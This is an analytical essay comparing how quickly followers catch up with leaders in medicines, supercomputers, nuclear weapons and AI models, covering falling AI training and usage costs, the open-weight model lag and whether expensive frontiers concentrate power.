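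The Association for Accessible Medicines (2025) estimates that generics and biosimilars saved $467 billion in 2024, of which biosimilars accounted for only $20.2 billion, or about 4%. This is partly because biosimilars started later and the original biologics get 12 years of exclusivity. But even when protection is about to end, companies may not think a copy is worth developing, and the association has warned of a "biosimilar void". In October 2025 the FDA proposed to stop requiring trials that compare effectiveness for many biosimilars. If that lowers development costs enough, more companies may enter the market, though they would still face the patents on the original drugs.

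### Shortages and sudden price rises

Competition can push a drug's price so low that few companies want to keep making it. Conrad and Lutter note that very low prices may in some cases be related to shortages. In 2023 American hospitals ran short of cisplatin, an old and cheap cancer drug, after a factory in India that made about half of the US supply stopped production over quality problems. The other makers had little spare capacity, partly because a drug that sells for a few dollars a vial earns too little to cover the cost of idle machinery.

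Low prices don't fully explain the shortages, since many pills are just as cheap and seldom run out. Shortages are most common among injectable drugs, which need sterile factories that are expensive to build and maintain. Hospitals also can't easily tell which suppliers are more reliable, so they have little reason to pay one more than another. Generic makers use shortages to argue for higher prices, but higher prices would help only if buyers paid them to reliable factories.

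An old medicine can become expensive when only one company still makes it. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals bought Daraprim, which had been sold since the 1950s to treat a parasitic infection, and raised its price from $13.50 to $750 a pill. No patent prevented other companies from copying the drug, but none had US approval for a generic version, and getting approval takes years.

### HIV drugs: copying before the date

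Patents are national, so a company can lawfully copy a drug in one country while a patent still protects it in another. In 2000 a year's treatment with the standard combination of three HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient in rich countries, and few of the millions of infected people in Africa could get it. India at that time granted patents on ways of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year.

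The FDA had approved the newest of the three drugs, nevirapine, in 1996, so the lag for poor countries was about five years, much less than half the usual American lag. Governments then made it easier to use such copies. In April 2001, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that allowed cheaper medicines. In November, the members of the World Trade Organization declared that any of them could license a company to make a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent. A year's treatment now costs poor countries around $40.

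Low prices alone did not get the drugs to patients. Most of the patients' governments could not afford even $350, and treatment spread mainly after international donors began to pay for it on a large scale. Buyers also needed assurance about quality, which the World Health Organization began to provide in 2001 by checking manufacturers. The FDA later reviewed copies that could be bought with American aid money for use abroad.

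Drug companies argued that early copying would remove the incentive to develop new medicines. For HIV drugs the lost incentive was probably small, because nearly all of the revenue came from rich countries, where the patents remained in force. The argument is stronger for diseases like sleeping sickness, which have hardly any rich patients, but patents on those drugs were never worth much either, and charities and governments have had to pay for most of the research.

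### Semaglutide: copying on the date

Semaglutide, the active ingredient in Novo Nordisk's Ozempic (for diabetes) and Wegovy (for weight loss), is the largest current example. Its patent in India expired on 20 March 2026. The Deccan Herald's *Semaglutide generics* reports that at least eight Indian companies launched copies the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozempic copies for $14 as the generic GLP-1 era starts in India* (2026) reports that about 42 manufacturers expected to sell them within the year. The cheapest generic starting dose cost 1,290 rupees ($14) a month, while Wegovy started at about $113 in India and $199 for Americans paying for it themselves.

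Some of the fall in price came before the date. Novo Nordisk had cut its Indian prices by up to 37% in November 2025, according to Business Today's *India's weight loss drug moment* (2026). Wegovy had gone on sale in India only in June 2025, according to Financial Express' *Weight-loss drug prices down 70-90% as generics hit the shelves* (2026), so it had about nine months there without generic competition.

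In the United States, protection continues into the 2030s. The FDA first approved semaglutide in December 2017, and the 14-year cap would allow an extended patent to last until December 2031, plus six months for studies in children. The lag from that approval is a little over eight years in India and about 14 in the United States.

Canada's protection ended in January 2026, before India's, but its regulator had not approved any copy when the Indian products went on sale. By the end of June it had approved three, including the first for weight loss (Winnipeg Free Press, *Canada approves first generic semaglutide injection for weight loss*, 2026). South Africa's regulator approved a copy from the Indian company Sun Pharma in July (ARY News, *Sun Pharma wins approval to launch generic Ozempic*, 2026). The end of a patent therefore sets the earliest date for copying, and slow approval can add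 months.

Semaglutide is also harder to copy than fluoxetine. It is a peptide (a short chain of the units that make up proteins). An industry executive quoted in Outlook Business' *One Goal, 50 Brands* (2026) says that only a handful of Indian companies can make such drugs consistently at scale, and complains that India has no clear procedure for proving that a peptide copy is equivalent. At least one company, Alkem, ran its own late-stage clinical trials in India before approval. Hatch-Waxman removed this kind of duplication for simpler drugs in the United States.

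Even at $14 a month, most people who might benefit may not get the drug. Before the launch, Indians were buying about 120,000 monthly units of semaglutide and similar drugs, and India has roughly 90 million diabetic adults. Pharmarack, a market research firm, expected sales to double within a few months, which would still be enough for well under 1% of those adults. In the opinion article *Why generic obesity drugs are unlikely to help those who need them*, Verma (2026) expects drug companies to keep access difficult in poorer countries.

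### What a dated rule needs

Setting a date when copying may begin has worked for drugs partly because each country has one regulator that every seller must satisfy. A company cannot sell a medicine through American pharmacies in any quantity without the FDA's approval, so the FDA can effectively keep a copy off the market for five years by refusing its application. Pharmacies and insurers do much of the enforcement, since they have little reason to buy an unapproved copy.

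A copier also has to find out how to make the drug. In exchange for protection, patent law requires applicants to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Generic makers can buy the finished drug and analyse it too. Some have complained that brand-name companies refused to sell them samples, and Congress passed a law against such refusals in 2019. Disclosure is incomplete for biologics because much of the knowledge lies in the manufacturing process, which a company can keep secret after the patents expire. As a result, copies of biologics arrive later and in smaller numbers.

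Finally, the owner must be able to identify the copier and take it to court. Generic makers have factories, bank accounts and regulatory approval that they could lose, so courts can enforce judgments against them. Barr waited for the courts while its application was pending for more than five years. Cipla, by contrast, could ignore the American patents on HIV drugs because Indian law gave the patent owners no grounds to sue. A rule that set a date for releasing an AI model would face the same difficulty if people could copy the model anonymously, or from a country that did not enforce the rule.

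## AI's rising and falling costs beside the three cases

How long rivals wait to copy an AI model depends on how fast costs fall, what the leading developers release and who can get enough chips. No law sets a date after which they may copy it. Since 2023, researchers have made many estimates of how fast costs fall, ranging from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year.

### What the largest training runs cost

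*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the final training run cost $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These estimates cover energy and the part of the hardware's value that the run used up. Buying the hardware costs far more ($7 billion for Colossus), but a cluster can train many models before its owner replaces it.

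The cost of leading AI training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a likely range of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.5 times a year covers only the years since 2020. If GPT-4's $40 million cost had grown 2.4 times a year, a leading run in early 2026 would have cost about $550 million. At 3.5 times a year, it would have cost about $1.7 billion.

Outsiders can't tell which is closer, because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 (those with private parameters) do not publish their training costs or how much computation they used. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is that of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

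Companies' total spending on computing is easier to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. But these totals include the cost of experiments and of answering customers' questions, so they give only a loose upper limit on the cost of any one model.

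*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the speed of the leading systems grew roughly 2.5 times a year, doubling about every nine months, while their hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year. The price of a given speed therefore fell by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, compared with 1.5 for conventional supercomputers since the Cray-1A. So if AI has become cheaper much faster than supercomputing did, cheaper chips are not the main reason.

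Running the best model has become more expensive too. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half the progress on GPQA-Diamond came with higher spending per question, although the share was much smaller on mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and Ord thinks it helps mostly by letting the model make good use of longer answers. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match what a model gains from 100 times more computation per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast, and that the data on reinforcement learning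 are limited. Both claims could be true, since the best model of the day could always be expensive to run while each older one gets cheap.

### The price of a given score

AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The price fell by a factor of about 19 per year.

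Broader studies disagree about how fast AI is getting cheaper. Epoch AI tracked the price per token at fixed test scores. Its newer report, Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye summarise that report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of reaching a given score. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for the whole market, like those statisticians use for computers.

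| Study | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Price per token at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole test at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Average posted price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

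Part of the disagreement comes from the number of tokens a model uses:

*cost per question = tokens used × price per token*

Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls 50-fold but the model uses five times as many tokens, the cost per question falls only 10-fold. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their rates of decline are lower than Epoch's rates for token prices. They also leave out the first year or so of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and include many more models.

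How fast the cost falls also depends on the age of the capability. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of reaching a score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first achieves it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. For example, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. That is a fall of roughly 80-fold a year, which is typical of a new capability but much too fast to apply to an old one.

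This slowdown changes the formula's estimate of when a capability becomes affordable. Suppose the annual fall in price shrinks steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there. A hundredfold fall then takes about 1.4 years, compared with 1.8 at a constant 13-fold a year, and a ten-thousandfold fall takes 4.2 years instead of 3.6. Customers who need a hundredfold fall therefore get access sooner than the average rate implies, while poorer customers who need a ten-thousandfold fall get it later.

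### Zhu's slower rate

Zhu's index falls most slowly because it covers the whole market, while the other studies mostly look at the best bargains. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to each model's capability score, estimated from many benchmarks, and measured how the price of constant capability changed from month to month. That price fell about 40% a year.

US statisticians track software prices by following the price of each product, and by that method AI prices fell only about 7% a year. AI companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, but release a better model at about the same price, so an index that follows individual models misses the improvement. The improvement also comes in bursts. Half the total fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when companies released several strong, cheap models, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

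Zhu's rate depends on which benchmarks go into the capability score. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed a pattern consistent with developers having trained on the questions. Dropping those six hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it lowers the estimated fall in price to about 30% a year, compared with 40% to 59% with all ten, depending on how Zhu treats measurement error. The estimate changes because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another, not just on their order.

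Customers ultimately care what it costs to finish a task. The first version of Zhu's paper reported a result on the price per completed task, but the current version withdraws it because the data cannot establish it. Three ways of calculating the change give a rise of about 36% a year, a rise of about 120% and a fall of about 38%, and each is compatible with no change. The weak point is the number of tokens per task, which the research firm Artificial Analysis measured once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number in earlier months.

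Zhu's evidence therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the rate of 13 times a year, especially since it covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options. The cost of real work could still be falling more slowly. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article argued that open-ended work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and that these get cheaper more slowly. That is plausible, because people's wages don't fall nearly that fast, but nobody has good data on it.

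### The price of training an equal model

All of these studies measure the cost of using a capability. There is less evidence on the cost of developing the same capability again, but it suggests that this cost falls more slowly.

| Capability | First cost | Later cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images with 93% accuracy | Over $1,000 (2017) | $5 (2021) | at least 3.8 times |
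| GPT-2 | $43,000 (2019) | $73 (2026) | 2.5 times |
| GPT-3 | At least $4.6 million (2020) | About a tenth of that (2022) | 3.2 times |
| GPT-4 | $40 million (2023) | $5.6 million (DeepSeek-V3, 2024) | 3.1 times |

The image classification and GPT-3 examples come from Pilz and colleagues, who note that the lower GPT-3 cost was a claim by the company Mosaic. The comparison in the last row is rougher. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The GPT-4 estimate uses a different accounting method, and V3 is the better model, so the figure of 3.1 probably understates the fall in cost.

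The cost of rebuilding an AI capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, so it takes about 4.2 years to fall a hundredfold. The price of using that capability falls by a factor of 13 a year, so it takes about 1.8 years. A customer can therefore buy cheap access to an old capability long before a developer with a hundredth of the original budget can rebuild it.

### Where the savings come from

AI prices can fall because chips get cheaper, methods need less computation, or sellers accept lower profits. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes by comparing open-weight models with the whole market. Anyone can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If the price of the best-value open-weight models falls more slowly than the price of the best-value models overall, shrinking profit margins probably explain the difference. Dividing the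 rate at which open-weight prices fall by the rate at which chips improve gives the contribution of better methods.

| Test | Total fall per year | Chips | Competition | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The three factors multiply to give the total. These estimates are uncertain, and the 90% confidence interval for the total runs from 2.4 to 11.5 on GPQA-Diamond and from 5.3 to 25.9 on AIME. The result also depends on counting only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only about 1.2 a year, and the data are consistent with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers optimise many models for other things, such as speed.

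Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies make large losses, so their investors are subsidizing part of the fall in prices. That could explain some of the fall for models that only one company sells. It explains less well why prices for open-weight models fell more than fourfold a year on both tests, because the many companies competing to sell them would have to keep increasing their subsidies at that rate.

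The factor for better methods is what remains after accounting for the other two, so it includes distillation and better training data. Some of it therefore comes from followers learning from leaders. Developers can read published methods for free, and DeepSeek has described the methods it used for V3. They can also start from the parameters of a released model and pay only for the changes they want.

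This may help explain why some estimates of progress in methods are much higher than 3 times a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates the yearly fall in the training computation needed to match an existing capability. Its method gives a 16- to 60-fold fall, but its author's overall estimate is about 20-fold. A commenter thought the results showed that the method was unreliable, and the author agreed that nobody should be confident in any particular number.

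Gundlach and colleagues measured the computation needed to run a model, which may fall at a different rate from the computation needed to train one. Measurements of catching up also include the benefit a follower gets from everything the leader has already found out. Still, a rate of 20 times a year is hard to reconcile with the examples of retraining. At that rate, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $200,000 when DeepSeek released V3, less than a twentieth of the cost of DeepSeek's final run. The mismatch may arise because few people try to rebuild an old model as cheaply as they can, so the examples show what somebody spent and not the lowest possible cost.

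### Advances that help only at large scale

Some better methods work only for developers who already have a lot of computing power. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance *compute-independent* if it helps by a similar factor at any scale. A *compute-dependent* advance does little for a small model, or makes it worse, but helps a large one. They measured each advance by its compute-equivalent gain:

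*gain = C_b / C_e*

Here *C_b* is the computation that the old method needs to reach a given performance, and *C_e* is what the new method needs.

The largest gains in their literature review were compute-dependent. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gave a gain of 20 to 50. Mixture of experts, which divides parts of a model into many sections and uses only a few of them for each token, gave about 7. Sparse attention, which saves work on long texts by comparing each token with only some of the others, gave about 5 to 7. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by one of Sanderson's co-authors, suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

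The group also trained small language models, with about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-2. At that size, three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent advances made the small models worse and only matched the older methods in larger ones. These results are consistent with the theory, but the experiments were too small to show the large gains reported in the literature.

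If the theory is right, leaders have an advantage in finding the best methods, because a small laboratory might see no benefit from one in small tests and drop it. Josephson reports the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most independent researchers can get.

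A follower doesn't have to find the method, though, and only needs enough computation for a published one to work. That amount gets cheaper every year. Sanderson and colleagues say that mixture of experts helps most in runs of more than 10^23 operations, about one five-thousandth of the figure for Grok 4. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 70,000 hours to do that. At $2 an hour, this would cost around $140,000, which a small company can afford. The transformer first beat its rivals in a run of 3.3 × 10^18 operations, which the same chip could finish in under three hours.

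Compute-dependent advances are therefore probably harder for followers to discover than to use. Export controls left DeepSeek with worse chips than its American rivals, but it still relied on several compute-dependent methods for V3. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as many chip-hours to train as V3, on better chips, and performed similarly or worse.

### How far behind open-weight models are

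When a developer releases a model's weights, followers get its capabilities without waiting for costs to fall. A May 2026 analysis by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that open models lag the best closed ones by 4 months. A 2024 Epoch AI study, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, had put the lag at about a year. The two studies may have measured the lag differently, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the lag has shortened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months.

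Two models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally capable, since developers can tune a model to well-known tests. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* says the Epoch report calls this practice "benchmark-maxxing".

The four-month lag applies to someone with enough hardware to run the best open model, which may need a whole server of AI chips. Epoch AI found that the lag is up to a year for someone with one consumer graphics card. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models were usually the best value for money at low and medium scores on GPQA-Diamond, while closed models mostly had the highest scores.

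The lag is short because a few companies spend heavily to stay close to the leaders and then release their models for free. If they stopped, other followers would have to wait until they could afford to train an equal model, which could take several years even with training costs falling by a factor of 3 each year. The short lag leaves defenders little time to prepare, but it depends on business decisions that could change within a few months.

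### The four cases side by side

AI's costs have both risen and fallen faster than those of the other three cases. The cost of training a leading model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, while the price of the top supercomputer rose about 6% a year after inflation and spending per new drug about 8% until 2010. Matching an old capability has become about 3 times cheaper each year to train and 5 to 13 times cheaper to use, compared with about 1.5 times for supercomputers and 1.1 times for the bomb. Roodman and Bye say that AI has become cheaper faster than computing, DNA sequencing, batteries or electricity did. But *The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that their computing series stops in 2001 and that the AI data cover only a few years.

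| Case | First-mover cost | Follower cost | Lag | What sets the lag | What remains scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | $55 million for about a teraflop/s (ASCI Red, 1997) | About $500,000 per teraflop/s (System X, 2003) | 8 to 15 years | Progress in chips, and how long owners keep old machines | Fast memory and connections; chips in large numbers |
| Medicine | Median $708 million, with failures and cost of capital | Usually a few million dollars for a simple pill | About 12 to 14 years in the US | Patents and regulatory exclusivity | Proof that a new drug works; for biologics, manufacturing know-how |
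| Fission bomb | $1.89 billion, or about $33 billion in 2023 dollars | About $1.3–1.5 billion in 2023 dollars (South Africa) | 4 years | Production of fissile material, and the decision to build | Fissile material |
| AI model | About $40 million (GPT-4, final run) | About $5.6 million (DeepSeek-V3, final run) | About 4 months | What developers release, and how much followers spend | AI chips in very large numbers |

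Each lag has a different end point (the No. 500 machine, the first generic, the first foreign test and the best open-weight model), so we can rank the cases only loosely by these figures. After the Soviet test in 1949, one more government had the bomb, whereas anyone who can run an open-weight model can use it once it is released. AI's lag would probably be shorter than four months if we measured it to the first rival company. The bomb's lag would be about 61 years if we measured it to the tenth country to build one, North Korea, which held its first test in 2006.

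The figures in the table also cover different things. The figure for medicines includes failed drugs, but the AI figures leave out failed experiments and unreleased models, which took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. GPT-4's full development therefore cost a good deal more than $40 million, and DeepSeek's published figure also leaves out its earlier research.

Chips are likely to stay scarce for some time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but the computation used in the leading training runs has grown about 5 times a year. Countries differ widely in how many chips they can get. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in China, which uses Chinese chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. A Chinese company can download the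 same open-weight models as an American one, but it may not be able to serve as many customers with them or run as many experiments to improve them.

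## Whether a costly leading edge concentrates capability

AI's leading edge costs far more to reach each year, and many people conclude that a few companies or governments will end up controlling the technology. Their argument has five steps:

1. The cost of reaching the leading edge keeps rising.
2. Few organisations have budgets that can rise as fast.
3. So only a few organisations lead.
4. Organisations that lead have power over those that follow.
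5. So a few organisations hold that power.

An expensive leading edge can concentrate capability even if its cost is not rising. The price of the top supercomputer has shown no steady trend since 2002, but only the United States, Japan and China have ever had the fastest machine on the TOP500 list. A price of half a billion dollars keeps most buyers out even if it never goes up. The argument for concentration does depend on the unstated assumptions that an organisation has to pay for the leading edge out of its own budget and that the second-best capability is worth much less than the best.

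### Small companies that invent expensive drugs

In 2019 the drug industry spent $83 billion on R&D, about ten times its annual spending in the 1980s after inflation, according to CBO's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. Yet small companies now invent most new drugs, which we would not expect if only large budgets could pay for them.

Small companies originated 65% of the new drugs launched worldwide from 2020 to 2024 (258 of 394), up from 43.5% from 2005 to 2009, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025). Leaving out drugs launched only in China lowers the recent share to 58%. The institute, which belongs to a company that sells data and trial services to drug makers, counts a company as small if it spends less than $200 million a year on R&D and has revenue below $500 million. It classifies each company by its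 size when it filed the first patent or began the first trial, so a company that grew large later still counts as small.

These drugs are not just minor variations on old ones. Okuyama (2023), in *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022*, studied drugs that act on a molecule no approved drug had acted on before. Small and medium-sized companies created 49% of those the FDA approved from 2011 to 2014, and 62% of those it approved from 2019 to 2022.

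Small companies can afford this because nobody has to commit the whole cost of a drug in advance. Suppose that a drug's early work costs $10 million and succeeds half the time, its middle trials cost $40 million and succeed 40% of the time, and its final trials cost $150 million and succeed 60% of the time. A company that completes every stage spends $200 million, but it needs only $10 million to start, and its investors can stop paying after any failure. On average they spend

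*10 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 150 = $60 million*

per candidate. Only 12% of candidates succeed, so each success costs an average of $500 million including the failures. No single company needs that much money, because investors who hold shares in many companies bear the cost of the failures between them.

Large companies then buy or license many of these drugs. According to the IQVIA Institute, 176 small companies brought 197 new drugs to the American market in the past decade. Larger companies later acquired 58 of the companies, and another 21 licensed their drugs to a larger company. Only 69 kept their drugs and continued operating. One of the acquired companies was Alexion, which Okuyama lists among the nine small companies that created more than one first-in-class drug. AstraZeneca bought it for $39 billion. So drug invention has become less concentrated, but control of successful drugs tends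 to move to large companies.

The system also depends on investors' willingness to fund it. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding dropped 20% in 2025* reports that initial public offerings raised only $3 billion in 2025, the least in a decade. But total funding was higher than in any of the past ten years except 2020, 2021 and 2024.

AI developers raise money from outside investors too, so their own budgets don't determine who can lead. But they need much more money, and their lead doesn't last as long. A new drug usually has 12 to 14 years on the American market before a generic arrives, which gives investors time to earn their money back. Open-weight models match the best closed ones in about four months, so an AI company's investors may have to pay for the next model before the last one has made a profit. Probably only a few companies can persuade investors to do that.

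### How much power the leaders get

Few companies build the fastest supercomputers, and few sites have them. HPE, which bought Cray in 2019, built El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, all of which belong to the US Department of Energy. But owning such a machine gives a laboratory little power over others, partly because extra speed brings diminishing returns. Halving the spacing of a weather model's grid in all three dimensions takes 16 times the computation, because the model then has eight times as many blocks and must take time steps half as long. LineShine is 770 times as fast as the No. 500 machine. If both could use their full speed, LineShine could run the same forecast with blocks about a fifth as long on each side. Its forecast would be better, but a centre with the No. 500 machine could still produce a useful one.

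Nuclear weapons are more concentrated than supercomputers. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of these were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Odessa Journal reports from SIPRI's figures that Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the military stockpiles, which works out at roughly 4,000 warheads each. TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise* gives each country more than 5,000, presumably because it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

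The other seven states have about 1,650 warheads between them. China has about 620 of these, according to Defence Industry Europe, and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now. The other six average about 170 each.

These small arsenals can still deter a much stronger enemy. Suppose that only 5% of a state's warheads would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. An attacker should then expect eight or nine nuclear explosions on its territory if the state has 170 warheads, and 200 if it has 4,000. Two hundred would be far worse, but hardly any government would accept even eight in return for anything it could gain by attacking. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first few warheads that are sure to survive, and a state that has those does not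 need to match the leader.

The survival rate is the weak point in this reasoning. A state with a large arsenal and good intelligence might hope to destroy a small one on the ground, which is one reason small nuclear powers spend money on hiding and moving their weapons. The United States also uses its arsenal to protect allies, which North Korea could not do with a few dozen warheads. Small arsenals do not deter every attack, either. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. Still, having a hundred times as many warheads gives a state much less than a hundred times as much power.

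### The access effect and the performance effect

Unlike warheads, AI capability gets cheaper so quickly that followers keep improving even on a fixed budget. An example with two budgets shows both effects that Pilz and colleagues described, and how much of the leader's advantage remains.

If $1 million buys one unit of computation today, a developer with $1 billion for training can train a model with 1,000 units, and a developer with $10 million can train one with 10. Now suppose that better chips and algorithms together make each dollar go ten times as far. The access effect is that the small developer can now train a model that needs 100 of today's units, because its cost has fallen from $100 million to $10 million. The performance effect is that the large developer's $1 billion now buys the equivalent of 10,000 of today's units, which nobody could afford before.

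The small developer has moved from 10 units to 100, but it is still a hundredfold behind. It needs another tenfold gain to reach the 1,000 units that the large developer started with, and the two gains together take about 4.2 years if training costs keep falling threefold a year. By then the large developer has the equivalent of 100,000 units even on a constant budget, and in practice its budget has grown.

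Pilz and colleagues argue that when a capability appears suddenly at some level of computation, the large developer gains a temporary monopoly, because others can't offer even a poor version until they reach the same level. They also argue that a lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling, since the leader gets close to it and the others catch up. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps with that task. But a leader can keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for example by building its model into products that people already use. In direct competition, such as trading shares or arguing a lawsuit, even a slightly better model may be enough to win most of the rewards.

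### Whether cheap models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that models trained on small budgets will come close to the best ones even if the leaders keep increasing their spending. They based this on *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Earlier experiments had found that loss *L* falls with the computation *C* used in training roughly as

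*L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7*

No model can reduce the loss below 1.7, because text is not perfectly predictable. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so the first $1 billion spent on training reduces the loss much more than the second.

Their model gives one developer a constant $1,000 and lets a leader that starts with the same sum increase its spending by a factor of 3.57 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year. The gap between the two developers' losses widens, peaks, and then shrinks. With these growth rates it peaks after about 3.3 years, when the leader is spending about 70 times as much as the small developer and the gap equals about 24% of the avoidable loss that both started with. After ten years the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap is down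 to about 10%.

People who only want to use a model catch up sooner than those who want to train one. If the cost of running a model falls tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can run one ten times larger, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate corresponds to about 100 times as much training computation. Users have caught up once they can afford to run the largest model available.

Gundlach and colleagues also point out that the main weakness of relying on loss is that it may barely improve when a model gains an ability that matters a great deal to its users. For example, only a small fraction of ordinary text involves arithmetic, so a model that learned to add would improve its average loss very little. The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, but developers now also train models by reinforcement learning and on text that other models wrote, which could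 teach them skills that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for such models.

### What decides between the two

In both arguments, followers improve and leaders stay ahead for some time. They differ on whether the lead eventually stops mattering, and the answer depends on how we measure performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also worked on, shows that the same two models can converge on one measure and move apart on another.

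To see how, suppose that a model has a small chance *ε* of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task, and that the steps are independent. The longest task it can finish half the time has

*n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε*

steps. A model that fails at 1% of steps can manage about 69 steps, and one that fails at 0.5% can manage about 138. The difference in error rates is only half a percentage point, but the better model can do jobs twice as long.

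The table applies this to the developers with $10 million and $1 billion, before and after the tenfold gain in efficiency, on the assumption that errors fall with computation at the same rate as avoidable loss. Errors and task lengths are relative to a model trained with one unit.

| Measure | $10 million, before | $1 billion, before | Gap before | $10 million, after | $1 billion, after | Gap after |
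|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10 | 1,000 | 990 | 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Error rate | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Task length | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

The gap in error rates between the cheap and expensive models shrinks by about 30%, while the gap in task length grows by about 43%. Customers who want short jobs done correctly will soon find the cheap model nearly as good, but those who want to delegate the longest possible jobs will keep paying for the expensive one.

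Diminishing returns are therefore not enough to make small budgets catch up. If performance rose by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in computation, returns to spending would diminish steeply, but the gap between two constant budgets would never close. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes in the long run if performance has an upper limit. Without a limit, it closes only if performance rises extremely slowly. In the borderline case, performance rises by a fixed amount each time the computation is squared. Whether small budgets catch up therefore depends mainly on whether the performance people want has an upper limit.

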